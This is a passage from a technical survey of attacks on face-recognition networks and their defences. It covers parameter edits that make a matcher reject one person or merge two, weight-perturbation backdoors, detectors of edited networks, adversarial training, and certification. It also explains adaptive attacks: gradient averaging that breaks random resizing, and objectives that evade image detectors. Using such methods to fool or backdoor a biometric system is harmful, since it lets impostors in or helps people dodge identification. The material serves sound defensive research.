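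The system then compares what is left. For two photographs with embeddings a and b, the match score after the edit is

cos θ′ = [ a · b − (a · u)(b · u) ] / √[ (1 − (a · u)²)(1 − (b · u)²) ]

Suppose two photographs of an unrelated person have a score of 0.60, and each embedding has a typical chance overlap of 0.044 with u. The score becomes 0.599, and the decision stays the same.

Now suppose the photographs show the chosen person, and each embedding lies 28 degrees from u, the average angle from a person's centre that Deng and colleagues found for ArcFace. Each embedding then has an overlap of 0.88 with u, and the edit removes 78% of its squared length. If the embeddings have nothing in common apart from u, their score is 0.88², or about 0.78, before the edit and zero afterwards, because the numerator becomes zero. What remains of each embedding reflects pose, light and other things that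 vary between photographs. Some photographs share these, which may be why a few genuine pairs still matched.

The parameter change has little effect even on a fairly similar person. If that person's average embedding lies 60 degrees from u and the other assumptions stay the same, the score of their genuine pairs falls from 0.78 to about 0.73.

The edit merges two people by removing the direction in which their average embeddings differ. If those averages were perpendicular, each loses half its squared length, and the two become identical. Under the same 28-degree assumption, the score between a photograph of one person and a photograph of the other rises from 0 to about 0.64, well above the ArcFace threshold of 0.284. The calculation does not depend on what the two people look like, as long as their embeddings start out roughly perpendicular. This fits the finding that very different-looking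 celebrities were no harder to merge than random pairs.

These failures barely change an average over many people. If a million people each use a system once and the edit makes it always reject one of them, the overall false non-match rate rises by at most one in a million. In the experiments with random people, Zehavi and colleagues chose only people who do not appear in LFW, so the accuracy test on LFW could reveal side effects on others but not the failure itself. Average error again hides the worst case, which here is a particular person rather than a particular version of an image.

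The side effects add up when one network contains many edits. Rejection edits for ten celebrities together lowered accuracy on LFW by 0.48 points, and merging four pairs lowered it by 0.37 points. In later tests, reported in the unpublished working draft *WIP* (Khan, Smith and Kulkarni, 2026), merging 40 pairs reduced accuracy from 99.8% to 89.8%, and rejection edits for 40 people reduced it by about 3 points. Edits are therefore hard to notice in the average accuracy only if they affect a few people.

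### An earlier study that searched at random

Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, tried to make a network accept one chosen impostor as one chosen user. They made random changes to 1% of the weights in the first layer of a ResNet-50 face network, kept the version with the best results, and continued from there for 300 to 400 trials.

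The researchers tried 150 impostor-user pairs. For 38% of them, the search found a network that accepted the impostor at least 15% of the time while accuracy on everything else stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its original 88.7%. For 15% of the pairs, the network accepted the impostor at least 40% of the time. These rates may be somewhat too high, because the search picked the best of several hundred networks by their results on validation images, and the paper describes no separate final test.

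Merging by geometry succeeded far more often, with smaller side effects. Zehavi and colleagues compare their average success rate of 94.82% with about 37% for the earlier method. The comparison is inexact because the two groups used different networks, thresholds and accuracy limits. The 37% probably covers only the combinations where the search reached at least 15%, so the average over all 150 would be lower.

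The earlier study changed far fewer weights. Each trial changed about 94 of the 9,408 weights in the first layer of a standard ResNet-50, whereas editing out a direction can change every weight in the last layer. Yet the earlier method was less effective. How selectively a change acts depends much more on its direction than on how many weights it changes.

### Detecting an edited network

Some networks resist last-layer edits without any special defence. In *Variance Dichotomy in Feature Spaces of Facial Recognition Systems*, Bowditch, Paterson and colleagues (2025) found that the edits worked less well on several leading pretrained systems whose embeddings lie close to a subspace with fewer dimensions than the full embedding space.

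A possible reason is geometric. If embeddings vary in only 50 directions instead of 512, removing one direction takes an average of 2% of an unrelated embedding's squared length, about ten times as much as with 512, so the edit disturbs other people's embeddings more. But Bowditch and colleagues call this a weak defence and propose a way for an attacker to overcome it.

Removing a direction can also leave a trace in the parameters, because the last layer's output no longer fills all 512 dimensions. Zehavi and colleagues suggest checking for a missing dimension, but they also describe a version of their edit that passes this check.

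Khan and colleagues look for a contradiction inside the network instead. An edit to the last layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, and those layers still separate the chosen people correctly. The detector compares two photographs at an earlier layer and again at the last one. At each layer, it uses distances measured on 64 genuine and 64 impostor pairs to estimate how strongly the new distance points to different people:

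r = p(distance | different people) / [ p(distance | same person) + p(distance | different people) ]

If the earlier layer gives 0.99 and the last layer 0.03, the difference is 0.96 and the detector flags the pair. It doesn't need a clean copy of the network.

Tests of the detector covered 1,000 networks with one merged pair each and 1,000 with rejection edits for four people each. At a false-positive rate of 0.001, it flagged 95.6% of merged pairs but only 92.0% of the genuine pairs that rejection edits affected. The draft's headline figure of over 95% therefore applies only to merging. Rejection edits are harder to detect because they push some genuine pairs only slightly apart.

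A false-positive rate of 0.001 may still be too high for routine use. If ten of a million comparisons involved merged people, the detector would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 1,000 unaffected comparisons, so only about 1% of its alarms would be correct. At the strictest setting reported for merging, a false-positive rate of 0.000016, it flagged 88.9% of merged pairs. In the same example, that would give about nine correct alarms and 16 false ones.

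The method also assumes that the attacker changed nothing before the last layer. Dumford and Scheirer's changes to the first layer would affect both measurements, which might then agree on the wrong answer. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they expect merged people who look alike to be harder to detect than merged people who look very different. They tested one FaceNet model, so the detection rates may not hold for other networks.

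### Why file hashes do not settle the matter

Dumford and Scheirer recommend regularly computing a hash of the network's file, which is a short code computed from the file's contents, and comparing it with a stored value. A changed hash shows that the file has changed, and with a good hash function, nobody can in practice make a different file with the same hash. The check works well if the operator has a trustworthy hash of exactly the network that should be running.

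A fine-tuned network has no such reference when it first arrives. Its file is supposed to differ from the original, and an operator would expect the difference to be in the last layer. Its hash will not match the original's, whether the supplier tuned the network honestly, edited it to reject one person, or did both. A hash published by the supplier only confirms that the file arrived as the supplier released it. Khan and colleagues add that an attacker could time an edit to coincide with a planned update, and that a hash would not reveal which people the edit affects.

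Hash checks can fail for other reasons. Dumford and Scheirer mention weak hash functions, networks whose stored parameters change in normal operation, and intruders who control the operating system and present the original file to the checking program. Bit flips in working memory may also never change the stored file, and Abumandour and colleagues caused such flips without access to it.

An operator could avoid much of the problem by fine-tuning the network in-house, starting from an original with a known hash. Otherwise, the operator could score the same photographs of enrolled people with the original and the tuned network, and look for any person whose own photographs now match each other much less closely, or any two people whose photographs now match much more closely. This would probably reveal an edit aimed at someone in the gallery, but would miss one aimed at someone whose photographs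 the operator does not have. Honest fine-tuning could also produce some large changes.

### Compression to fewer bits

Quantization changes nearly every parameter slightly, without targeting any particular person. Rounding to one of 256 evenly spaced values moves a parameter by at most half a step (the gap between neighboring values), whereas flipping the highest bit of an 8-bit number moves it by 128 steps. If the rounding errors are roughly random, their effects on a match score should mostly cancel.

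Even random errors could harm some people more than others. If compression lowers cosine scores by 0.01, a genuine pair with a score of 0.55 still matches at a threshold of 0.284, but a genuine pair with a score of 0.29 does not. People whose genuine scores often lie near the threshold, for example because their enrolled photographs are old or poor, would lose more matches. If they make up 1% of users and their false non-match rate rises from 3% to 8% while nobody else's changes, the overall rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points.

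None of these studies measured whether this happens in a face matcher. Abumandour and colleagues report that their ResNet18, which classifies objects rather than faces, was 82.4% accurate when trained for 6-bit weights and 81.7% accurate when trained for 4-bit weights. On 1,000 images, that difference could mean seven new errors and no corrections, or 60 new errors and 53 corrections, and the two averages don't show which.

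To find out, researchers would have to run the same face network before and after compression, reset the threshold to give both versions the same false match rate, and count the reversed decisions for each person or group. LFW is too small for this because it averages only 2.3 photographs per person. A rise from 3% to 8% in one group would show up clearly with several hundred genuine pairs from that group, ideally from many different people.

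## What makes face matching more robust, and what it costs

Ordinary training does not penalize a network for using patterns that a change of one brightness step can reverse. The most direct remedy is to include such changes in the training images. Developers can also reject or clean altered images before they reach the network, or build a matcher whose decisions provably stay the same under small changes.

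### Training on the worst changes

Adversarial training replaces each training photograph with the version that the network currently handles worst. For N photographs xᵢ of people yᵢ, with w for the parameters, L for the loss and ε for the budget, it solves

min over w of (1/N) Σ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_w(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) ]

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, searching for the change within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the altered photographs. The two steps alternate, so the attack adapts as the network improves.

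Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. For their benchmark, Yang and colleagues approximated it with nine gradient steps, limiting changes to 8 brightness levels. Each parameter update then takes about ten gradient computations instead of one, so training requires roughly ten times as much computation.

The table compares six of their nine defended networks with the fifteen undefended ones. The middle columns give the median smallest change that the iterated method needed under the maximum norm, and the last two give the median RMS change that Carlini and Wagner's method needed. All changes are in brightness steps.

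| Defence | LFW accuracy (%) | Dodging, iterated | Impersonation, iterated | Dodging, Carlini–Wagner | Impersonation, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (range of 15) | 98.2–99.7 | 1.06–1.78 | 0.77–1.41 | 0.54–0.85 | 0.39–0.71 |
| JPEG compression | 99.6 | 2.77 | 2.23 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 99.6 | 2.00 | 1.12 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 1.86 | 2.02 |
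| Adversarial training | 91.3 | 10.34 | 10.23 | 2.06 | 2.14 |
| TRADES | 91.0 | 10.59 | 10.30 | 2.38 | 2.51 |
| Adversarial training, ArcFace loss | 87.7 | 9.89 | 11.42 | 1.86 | 2.35 |

Adversarial training raised the median dodging change to about 10.3 steps, six to ten times the figure for undefended networks. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, did about as well. It lowers the loss on unchanged photographs and separately penalises any difference between the outputs for the original and altered versions. Under the RMS norm, the gain was only two- to fourfold. The networks had trained on changes limited by the maximum norm, so they had less exposure to stronger changes to fewer pixels.

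With adversarial training, accuracy on unchanged photographs fell to 91.3%. That is about 520 mistakes on the 6,000 pairs of LFW, compared with 24 for a network with 99.6% accuracy. LFW uses a lenient threshold, so the drop would probably be much greater at one false match in a million. Part of the drop may come from the training photographs. The adversarially trained networks were trained on CASIA-WebFace, a fairly small collection, while several of the undefended ones are public models trained by other groups. Angular-margin losses, which help ordinary face networks, lowered accuracy further here, to between 85.0% and 88.9%.

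These networks date from 2020 and 2021. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that they would also cope worse with fog, blur and noise.

### Attacks designed for the defence

In the table, JPEG compression did not visibly reduce accuracy, and it more than doubled the change that the iterated method needed for many networks. Compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and a faint perturbation consists largely of such detail. But against Carlini and Wagner's method, the median change needed was 0.75 steps, well inside the range for networks without any defence.

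On undefended networks, Carlini and Wagner's method found changes 2% to 9% smaller than the iterated method did under the same norm. With JPEG compression, it found changes 45% smaller (0.75 steps instead of 1.36). Small changes could therefore still reverse a match, and compression had only made them harder for the iterated method to find. Compression rounds numbers, and rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so it can remove the gradient that the search follows. An attacker who knows this can apply the compression when computing the match score and ignore it when computing the gradient.

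An attack that takes the defence into account in this way is called adaptive. Random resizing and padding shows why defences need to be tested against adaptive attacks. This defence randomly changes the size and position of the image before each decision, so a gradient computed for one random version may be wrong for the next. In the table, it does nearly as well as adversarial training under the RMS norm, with almost no loss of accuracy.

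Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, had already defeated this defence on photographs of everyday objects. They averaged the gradient over many random versions t of the image:

average gradient ≈ (1/k) Σ ∇ L(f(tⱼ(x)), y)

A change that follows this average works for most sizes and positions instead of just one. Limited to about 8 brightness steps, such changes reduced the defended classifier's accuracy to 0%, even though the three researchers counted an attempt as successful only if the classifier failed in all ten random runs. In the same paper, they broke seven published defences wholly or in part, including random resizing.

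Yang and colleagues' attack formulas for their benchmark contain no such average, so their figure of 1.86 steps for random resizing is probably too favourable. Their figure for adversarial training is more trustworthy because that method leaves the gradient intact. Every figure in the table is still only an upper bound on the smallest change, and Kilany and Mahfouz warn that adversarially trained face networks remain vulnerable to kinds of attack they were not trained on.

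### Newer results

The 2025 competition that Tremoço and colleagues organised allows a more recent comparison on faces. Teams submitted matchers with added defences, without knowing which attacks the organisers would use. Two of the four attacks, SI-FGSM and PI-FGSM, used gradients from a separate ArcFace model. SI-FGSM averages gradients over scaled copies of the image, and PI-FGSM concentrates the change in patches. Of the other two attacks, one drew a grid of black lines over the face and the other altered the most significant bit of pixel values.

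The winning team blurred each image slightly and passed it to a FaceNet model. A second team cleaned the images with a restoration network before matching them, and a third used adversarial training. The table gives the error rate on unaltered pairs at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. Below that is the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

| Test | Blur | Restoration | Adversarial training |
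|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pairs, equal error rate | 4.1 | 12.9 | 39.2 |
| SI-FGSM, dodging | 14.0 | 20.8 | 41.3 |
| SI-FGSM, impersonation | 6.1 | 10.9 | 47.1 |
| PI-FGSM, dodging | 40.6 | 27.6 | 41.2 |
| PI-FGSM, impersonation | 19.8 | 13.9 | 46.8 |
| Black grid, dodging | 71.1 | 73.2 | 53.8 |
| Most significant bit, dodging | 81.8 | 99.9 | 95.0 |

The adversarially trained matcher came last, but this is weak evidence about adversarial training as a method. The network's error rate on unaltered photographs was 39.2%, and guessing would give 50%, so it had barely learned to recognise faces. The gradient-based attacks added only a few percentage points to its error rate.

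Blurring probably helps against an attacker who does not expect it, but the results do not show that it is a strong defence. The organisers computed their changes on a network without blur and did not adapt them. Because blurring simply averages neighbouring pixels, an attacker who knows about it can include it in the gradient calculation and put the changes into coarser patterns that survive.

All three teams did worst against the grid and the altered bits. These changes are plainly visible and are made without gradients, so they are closer to image damage than to the small perturbations that reverse matches in white-box tests. A defence that fails against one kind of change can still do well against the other.

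Researchers have put far more computing power into adversarial training on everyday images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura (2024) trained a network whose worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 74% under a standard set of strong attacks with a budget of 8 steps. It classified about 94% of unchanged images correctly, while the best undefended networks approach 100%. Based on the trend across network sizes and amounts of data, they predicted that worst-case accuracy would level off near 90%.

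They then showed people some of the altered images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. In these 32-by-32-pixel images, a change of up to 8 steps sometimes alters what the image shows, so part of the remaining error does not reflect a flaw in the network. It is unclear whether the same would happen with a face crop, which has about twelve times as many pixels.

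### Detecting altered images

A detector tries to recognise and reject altered images, so the matcher can stay as it is. In the detection part of the 2025 competition, the best overall entry missed 0.19% of altered images but also flagged 3.47% of unaltered ones. One entry raised no false alarms because it never flagged any image. The entry with the next-lowest false-alarm rate flagged 0.43% of unaltered images but missed 8.73% of altered ones.

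How often an alarm is correct depends on how common altered images are. Suppose a service receives a million photographs and 100 of them are altered. The best overall detector would catch nearly all 100 but also stop about 34,700 honest users, so roughly one alarm in 350 would be correct. The more cautious detector would catch 91 and stop about 4,300 honest users, so about one alarm in 48 would be correct. Such a detector could trigger a second photograph or a closer check, but few services could tolerate rejecting everyone it flags.

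In training, the winning detector learned to tell ten kinds of attack apart. One of the four test attacks, PI-FGSM, was among those ten, so only three were new. On the black grid attack, the more cautious detector ranked an altered image as more suspicious than an unaltered one only 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The competition's attackers also made no attempt to avoid detection. With s(x′) for the detector's suspicion score, an attacker who knows the detector can try to dodge recognition by maximising

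D(x′, r) − λ s(x′)

where λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying undetected. Carlini and Wagner (2017) changed the attack's objective in this spirit for *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, and defeated all ten detectors they examined. Those detectors protected general image classifiers and are now old, but the competition results do not show that newer ones would survive the same test.

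### Cleaning images before matching

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation and keep the face. JPEG compression is an early example. According to *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025), such simple transformations worked only against small perturbations, and researchers moved on to networks that generate images.

The standard method today is DiffPure, as the survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes it. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learned to turn noise into realistic pictures step by step. DiffPure first mixes the image with random noise z,

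x_noisy = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

and then lets the diffusion model remove the noise. The value of a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the original survives. With enough noise, the faint perturbation is lost in it, and the model fills in what a natural picture would probably look like.

Too much noise also removes details of the original image. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (*Divide and Conquer*, 2025) argue that adding the same amount of noise everywhere damages ordinary pixels and can itself cause wrong decisions. They vary the amount across the image and report better results on three datasets than most earlier purification and adversarial training methods.

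The trade-off is awkward for faces because a matcher needs the details that distinguish one person from another. A purifier could replace a faint perturbation with a plausible but slightly wrong nose. Kilany and Mahfouz describe limiting this harm by purifying only the images that a detector has flagged. This spares honest users most of the damage, but any attack the detector misses reaches the matcher unpurified.

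Adaptive attacks can also target purification. *Enhancing Facial Privacy Protection via Weakening Diffusion Purification* (2025) aims to protect people's photographs from unwanted recognition with changes that survive purification. According to *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification*, existing methods are also slow and do poorly when the altered image differs more than slightly from the original.

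### Certificates for small changes

A failed attack does not prove that a system is robust, since a better attack might succeed. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget can alter a given decision. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of one family of certification methods, defines certified robust accuracy as the share of test samples that the system decides correctly and with a certificate for that budget. This share is a lower bound on worst-case accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound.

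#### Randomized smoothing

The most widely used method works with any network. Instead of deciding once, the system adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and takes the most common answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up, then no change with a Euclidean norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the majority decision. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) credits the formula to Cohen and colleagues. With only two possible answers, p_B is 1 − p_A, and the radius becomes the simpler σΦ⁻¹(p_A) that *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) uses.

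A flat boundary explains where the formula comes from. Among all networks that give answer A for a share p_A of the noisy copies, a change δ does most damage when A's region ends at a flat boundary and δ points straight at it. The share then falls to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Ford and colleagues' estimate of the distance to the nearest error has the same form. For an ordinary network it is only an estimate, because it assumes a flat boundary. For the smoothed system it is a guarantee, because a flat boundary is the worst case.

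This applies to a pair of photographs if the reference is fixed and the two answers are "match" and "no match". Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 64 brightness steps, a quarter of the range, and 99% of the noisy copies match. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so R is 64 × 2.33 = 149 steps. Dividing by √37,632 = 194 gives an RMS change of 0.77 steps. The system would have to recognise the face through heavy noise almost every time to guarantee its answer against changes of less than one brightness step per value.

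Larger guarantees soon become impossible. To certify a budget of 8 steps at every pixel, R must be at least 8 × 194 = 1,552 steps. With 99% agreement, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 667 steps, but the whole brightness range is only 255. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) derives upper limits on what smoothing can certify, and mentions a concurrent study that found the same difficulty with the maximum norm in high dimensions. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) summarises several such results, which suggest that the method is "doomed" for high-dimensional problems, and looks for ways around these limits.

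Smoothing is also slow because the system can only estimate p_A from a sample. Certifying a radius of 4σ at 99.9% confidence takes about 100,000 noisy copies of one image.

#### When the output is an embedding

A yes-or-no certificate covers one pair at a time. A face system would rather have one embedding that it can store and compare with a whole gallery. Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning*, therefore smooth the embedding itself, by averaging the embeddings of the noisy copies:

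g(x) = E[ f(x + z) ], where z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Probabilities of answers no longer enter into it. What matters is how fast the average can move when the image changes. Since every single embedding has length 1, a short calculation limits the speed:

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖₂ ≤ √(2/π) · ‖δ‖₂ / σ ≈ 0.8 ‖δ‖₂ / σ

Suppose two averaged embeddings are 0.9 apart and the system accepts distances up to 1.2. Any change that reverses the match must move the embedding by at least 0.3. With the same noise as before, that takes a Euclidean change of at least 0.3 × 64 / 0.8 = 24 steps, or an RMS change of 0.12. This guarantee is much weaker than the 0.77 for the yes-or-no decision, because the calculation allows for an embedding that always moves directly towards the threshold at the maximum rate.

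The length of the embedding is less of an obstacle. *RetrievalGuard* (2022), which certifies image search by a similar method, reports that its calculation depends only logarithmically on the number of dimensions, so an embedding of 512 numbers is not much harder to certify than one of 128.

#### Networks that cannot change quickly

Another approach is to make the network 1-Lipschitz, which means that its output never moves farther than its input. In *Towards Certifiably Robust Face Recognition*, Paik, Kim and colleagues (2024) proved that this condition is enough to certify a face matcher that compares angles, and found that the certified radius is proportional to the length of the embedding before rescaling.

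Simple geometry shows why length matters. If f(x) has length ℓ, moving its end point by a distance R turns it by at most the angle whose sine is R/ℓ. With γ for the number of degrees between the pair's current angle and the threshold, the match is safe from any change smaller than

R = ℓ · sin γ

A genuine pair at 45.6 degrees, with a threshold of 73.5 degrees, has γ = 27.9 degrees and R = 0.47ℓ. But ordinary face losses depend only on the vectors' directions, so they do nothing to make the vectors long. This is probably why Paik and colleagues obtained very small guarantees with the usual training. They propose a different training method that gives larger guarantees, and describe their implementation as a proof of concept.

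*Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tested this certified network and several adversarially trained ones on generated faces that are not small perturbations of a photograph. A certificate for small changes does not cover such faces. Faces made to transfer across networks worked better against the adversarially trained networks than an attack that queried the network's own scores, but the querying attack worked better against the certified network. A tester who tried only one kind of attack would have ranked the defences differently.

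For general images, *LipNeXt*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, scales 1-Lipschitz networks to billions of parameters and claims the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two other image collections. These gains may not carry over to face matching, where the network must compare people who were not in its training data.

A certificate can also fail because computers round numbers, while the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found cases where a formally verified certifier issued certificates that did not hold when the network ran on a computer. Someone who controls the parameters can produce false certificates for ordinary test images at standard budgets. Murray also shows how to correct for this by bounding the rounding errors separately.

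#### What Pérez and colleagues certified

Pérez and colleagues applied smoothing to pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses, the five attributes they had varied in their search for errors. They added noise to the strength of these attributes, not to the pixels, and certified 500 generated people with 10,000 samples each. Their guarantee therefore applies only to changes along these five directions in a face generator and does not cover small pixel changes.

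The average certified radius was 0.67 for ArcFace, and 0.58 and 0.53 for the two FaceNet models. The range of changes that the researchers considered harmless extends to 0.8 for smiling, so even ArcFace's average radius does not cover all of it. Few faces had a certificate for the whole range, although ArcFace still identified 84.9% of faces correctly under the original search.

Pérez and colleagues' certificates do not show that their conclusion, that stronger attacks could fool these models, is correct, because a missing certificate means only that the method found no proof of robustness. The certificates also apply to the smoothed version of each network, while the attack search was run on the original. The large gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack leaves the true worst-case accuracy uncertain.

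### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Adversarial training has lowered ordinary accuracy on both faces and everyday images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argue that this loss can be unavoidable. Their example resembles the one with 10,000 faintly different pixels. Together, those pixels identify the class almost perfectly, but changing each by two steps reverses the result. Their example also includes one patch that is plainly black or white and indicates the right class 95% of the time.

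A classifier that uses only the patch is right 95% of the time, whether or not somebody alters the image slightly. A classifier that also uses the faint pixels can come close to 100% on unaltered images. But an attacker with a budget of two steps can make the faint pixels look exactly as they would in the other class. The altered image then looks like one of the rare natural images in which patch and pixels disagree, and an accurate classifier has to follow the pixels in those. If the patch is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary accuracy is 1 − e, then

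worst-case accuracy ≤ e · p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95 and an ordinary accuracy of 99%, the worst-case accuracy is at most 0.01 × 19 = 19%. More training data does not raise this limit.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), a different group from the makers of the face benchmark, replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image collections do not look like this. In CIFAR-10, any two training images from different classes differ by more than 50 brightness steps at some pixel, while the alterations tested are usually limited to 8. If images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier can give each image the label of the nearest class. An image changed by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so its label stays the same. Such a classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust up to r. The researchers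 therefore blame current training methods for the loss of accuracy.

This proves that the conflict between accuracy and robustness is avoidable for separated classes, but the measured distances are weaker evidence than they seem. Two random images from the faint-pixel example would typically differ by more than 100 steps at some pixel, because each pixel varies so much. A finite sample from that example would therefore also pass the separation test, even though the conflict is provably unavoidable there. The perfect classifier also requires access to every image that each class can contain. A face matcher is used on people who were not in its training data, so it cannot look up the nearest known photograph of them.

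The results from Bartoldson and colleagues partly support both sides. More data and larger networks raised worst-case accuracy to 74% and kept ordinary accuracy at 94%, so poor training explains some of the loss of accuracy, as argued in the reply. But the predicted ceiling near 90% suggests that some loss will remain at this budget. Even when photographs of different classes are far apart, small changes to them can produce versions that people can no longer label correctly.

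For faces, the drop in accuracy from above 99% to 91.3% reflects one training recipe and a small collection, so it does not show how much accuracy must be lost to gain robustness. A fairer estimate would require adversarially training a network on a modern collection of many millions of face photographs, training an ordinary network on the same photographs, and comparing the two at a false match rate of one in a million.

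### Measures around the network

An operator who cannot retrain the network can still change how the system uses it. The simplest adjustment is the threshold. Take the earlier example in which a change of one brightness step moves the cosine by 0.30, with a genuine pair at 0.55 and an impostor pair at 0.05:

| Threshold | Smallest change for dodging | Smallest change for impersonation |
|---|---|---|
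| 0.284 | 0.89 steps | 0.78 steps |
| 0.45 | 0.33 steps | 1.33 steps |

The stricter threshold makes impersonation harder, but it makes dodging easier and rejects more honest users. It suits a locked door, where a false match does more harm than making someone try again. It would be a poor choice for finding people who want to avoid recognition. In both cases, the change needed to fool the system is still too small for people to notice.

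In controlled capture, the operator takes the photograph with its own camera, in steady light and at a fixed distance. This prevents people from submitting altered files and weakens faint printed perturbations, but patterned glasses can still fool the matcher. The whole path from camera to matcher must also be secure, because someone who can insert images into the data stream controls the pixels again. The operator cannot easily prevent this on a user's own phone or computer.

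Liveness checks look for signs such as depth or movement, and are designed to detect printed photographs, masks and replayed videos. They are weaker against patterned glasses, and do not help if somebody alters the file after capture or has edited the network's parameters. Tremoço and colleagues point out that NIST's evaluation covers presentation attacks but does not explicitly address adversarial examples. A good result in that evaluation is therefore not evidence of resistance to small changes.

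Requiring a second factor, such as a card or a PIN, means that a false match alone is not enough to get in. Suppose half of all impersonation attempts fool the matcher, and the impostor has three guesses at a random four-digit PIN. If fooling the matcher and guessing the PIN are independent, the chance of success is 0.5 × 3/10,000, or 0.015%. This does not hold if the impostor has already stolen the PIN. A second factor also does not prevent dodging, because a user whose face is rejected cannot get in even with the correct PIN, and a person in a crowd does not enter one.

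Human reviewers do not share the network's sensitivity to faint changes. If the network matches an altered photograph of one man to a photograph of another, a reviewer who compares the two pictures may see at once that they show different people. Human review works less well when the two look alike, as the top candidates in a large search often resemble the person searched for. People also make many mistakes with unfamiliar faces. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, found that trained officers who compared people with photographs accepted 14% of the photographs that showed somebody else.

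Human review usually begins when the software reports a match, so it catches impersonation more readily than dodging. When a search fails to return the right person, nothing prompts anyone to check. An operator could have reviewers check a random sample of the searches that found nobody, but they would have to find the right person in a gallery of millions without the software's help.
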